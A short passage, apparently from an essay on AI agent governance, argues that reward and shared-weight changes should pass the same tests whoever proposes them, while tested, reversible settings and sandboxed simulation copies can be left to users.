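The evidence doesn't support giving designers or end users complete control. It is reasonable to let users change settings and instructions that developers have tested across their full range, if the changes are easy to undo. Changes to a reward or to shared weights should pass the same tests whether a user or a developer proposes them. Designers and users could still try such changes in simulation on a separate copy of the agent, without waiting for an engineer or affecting anyone else.
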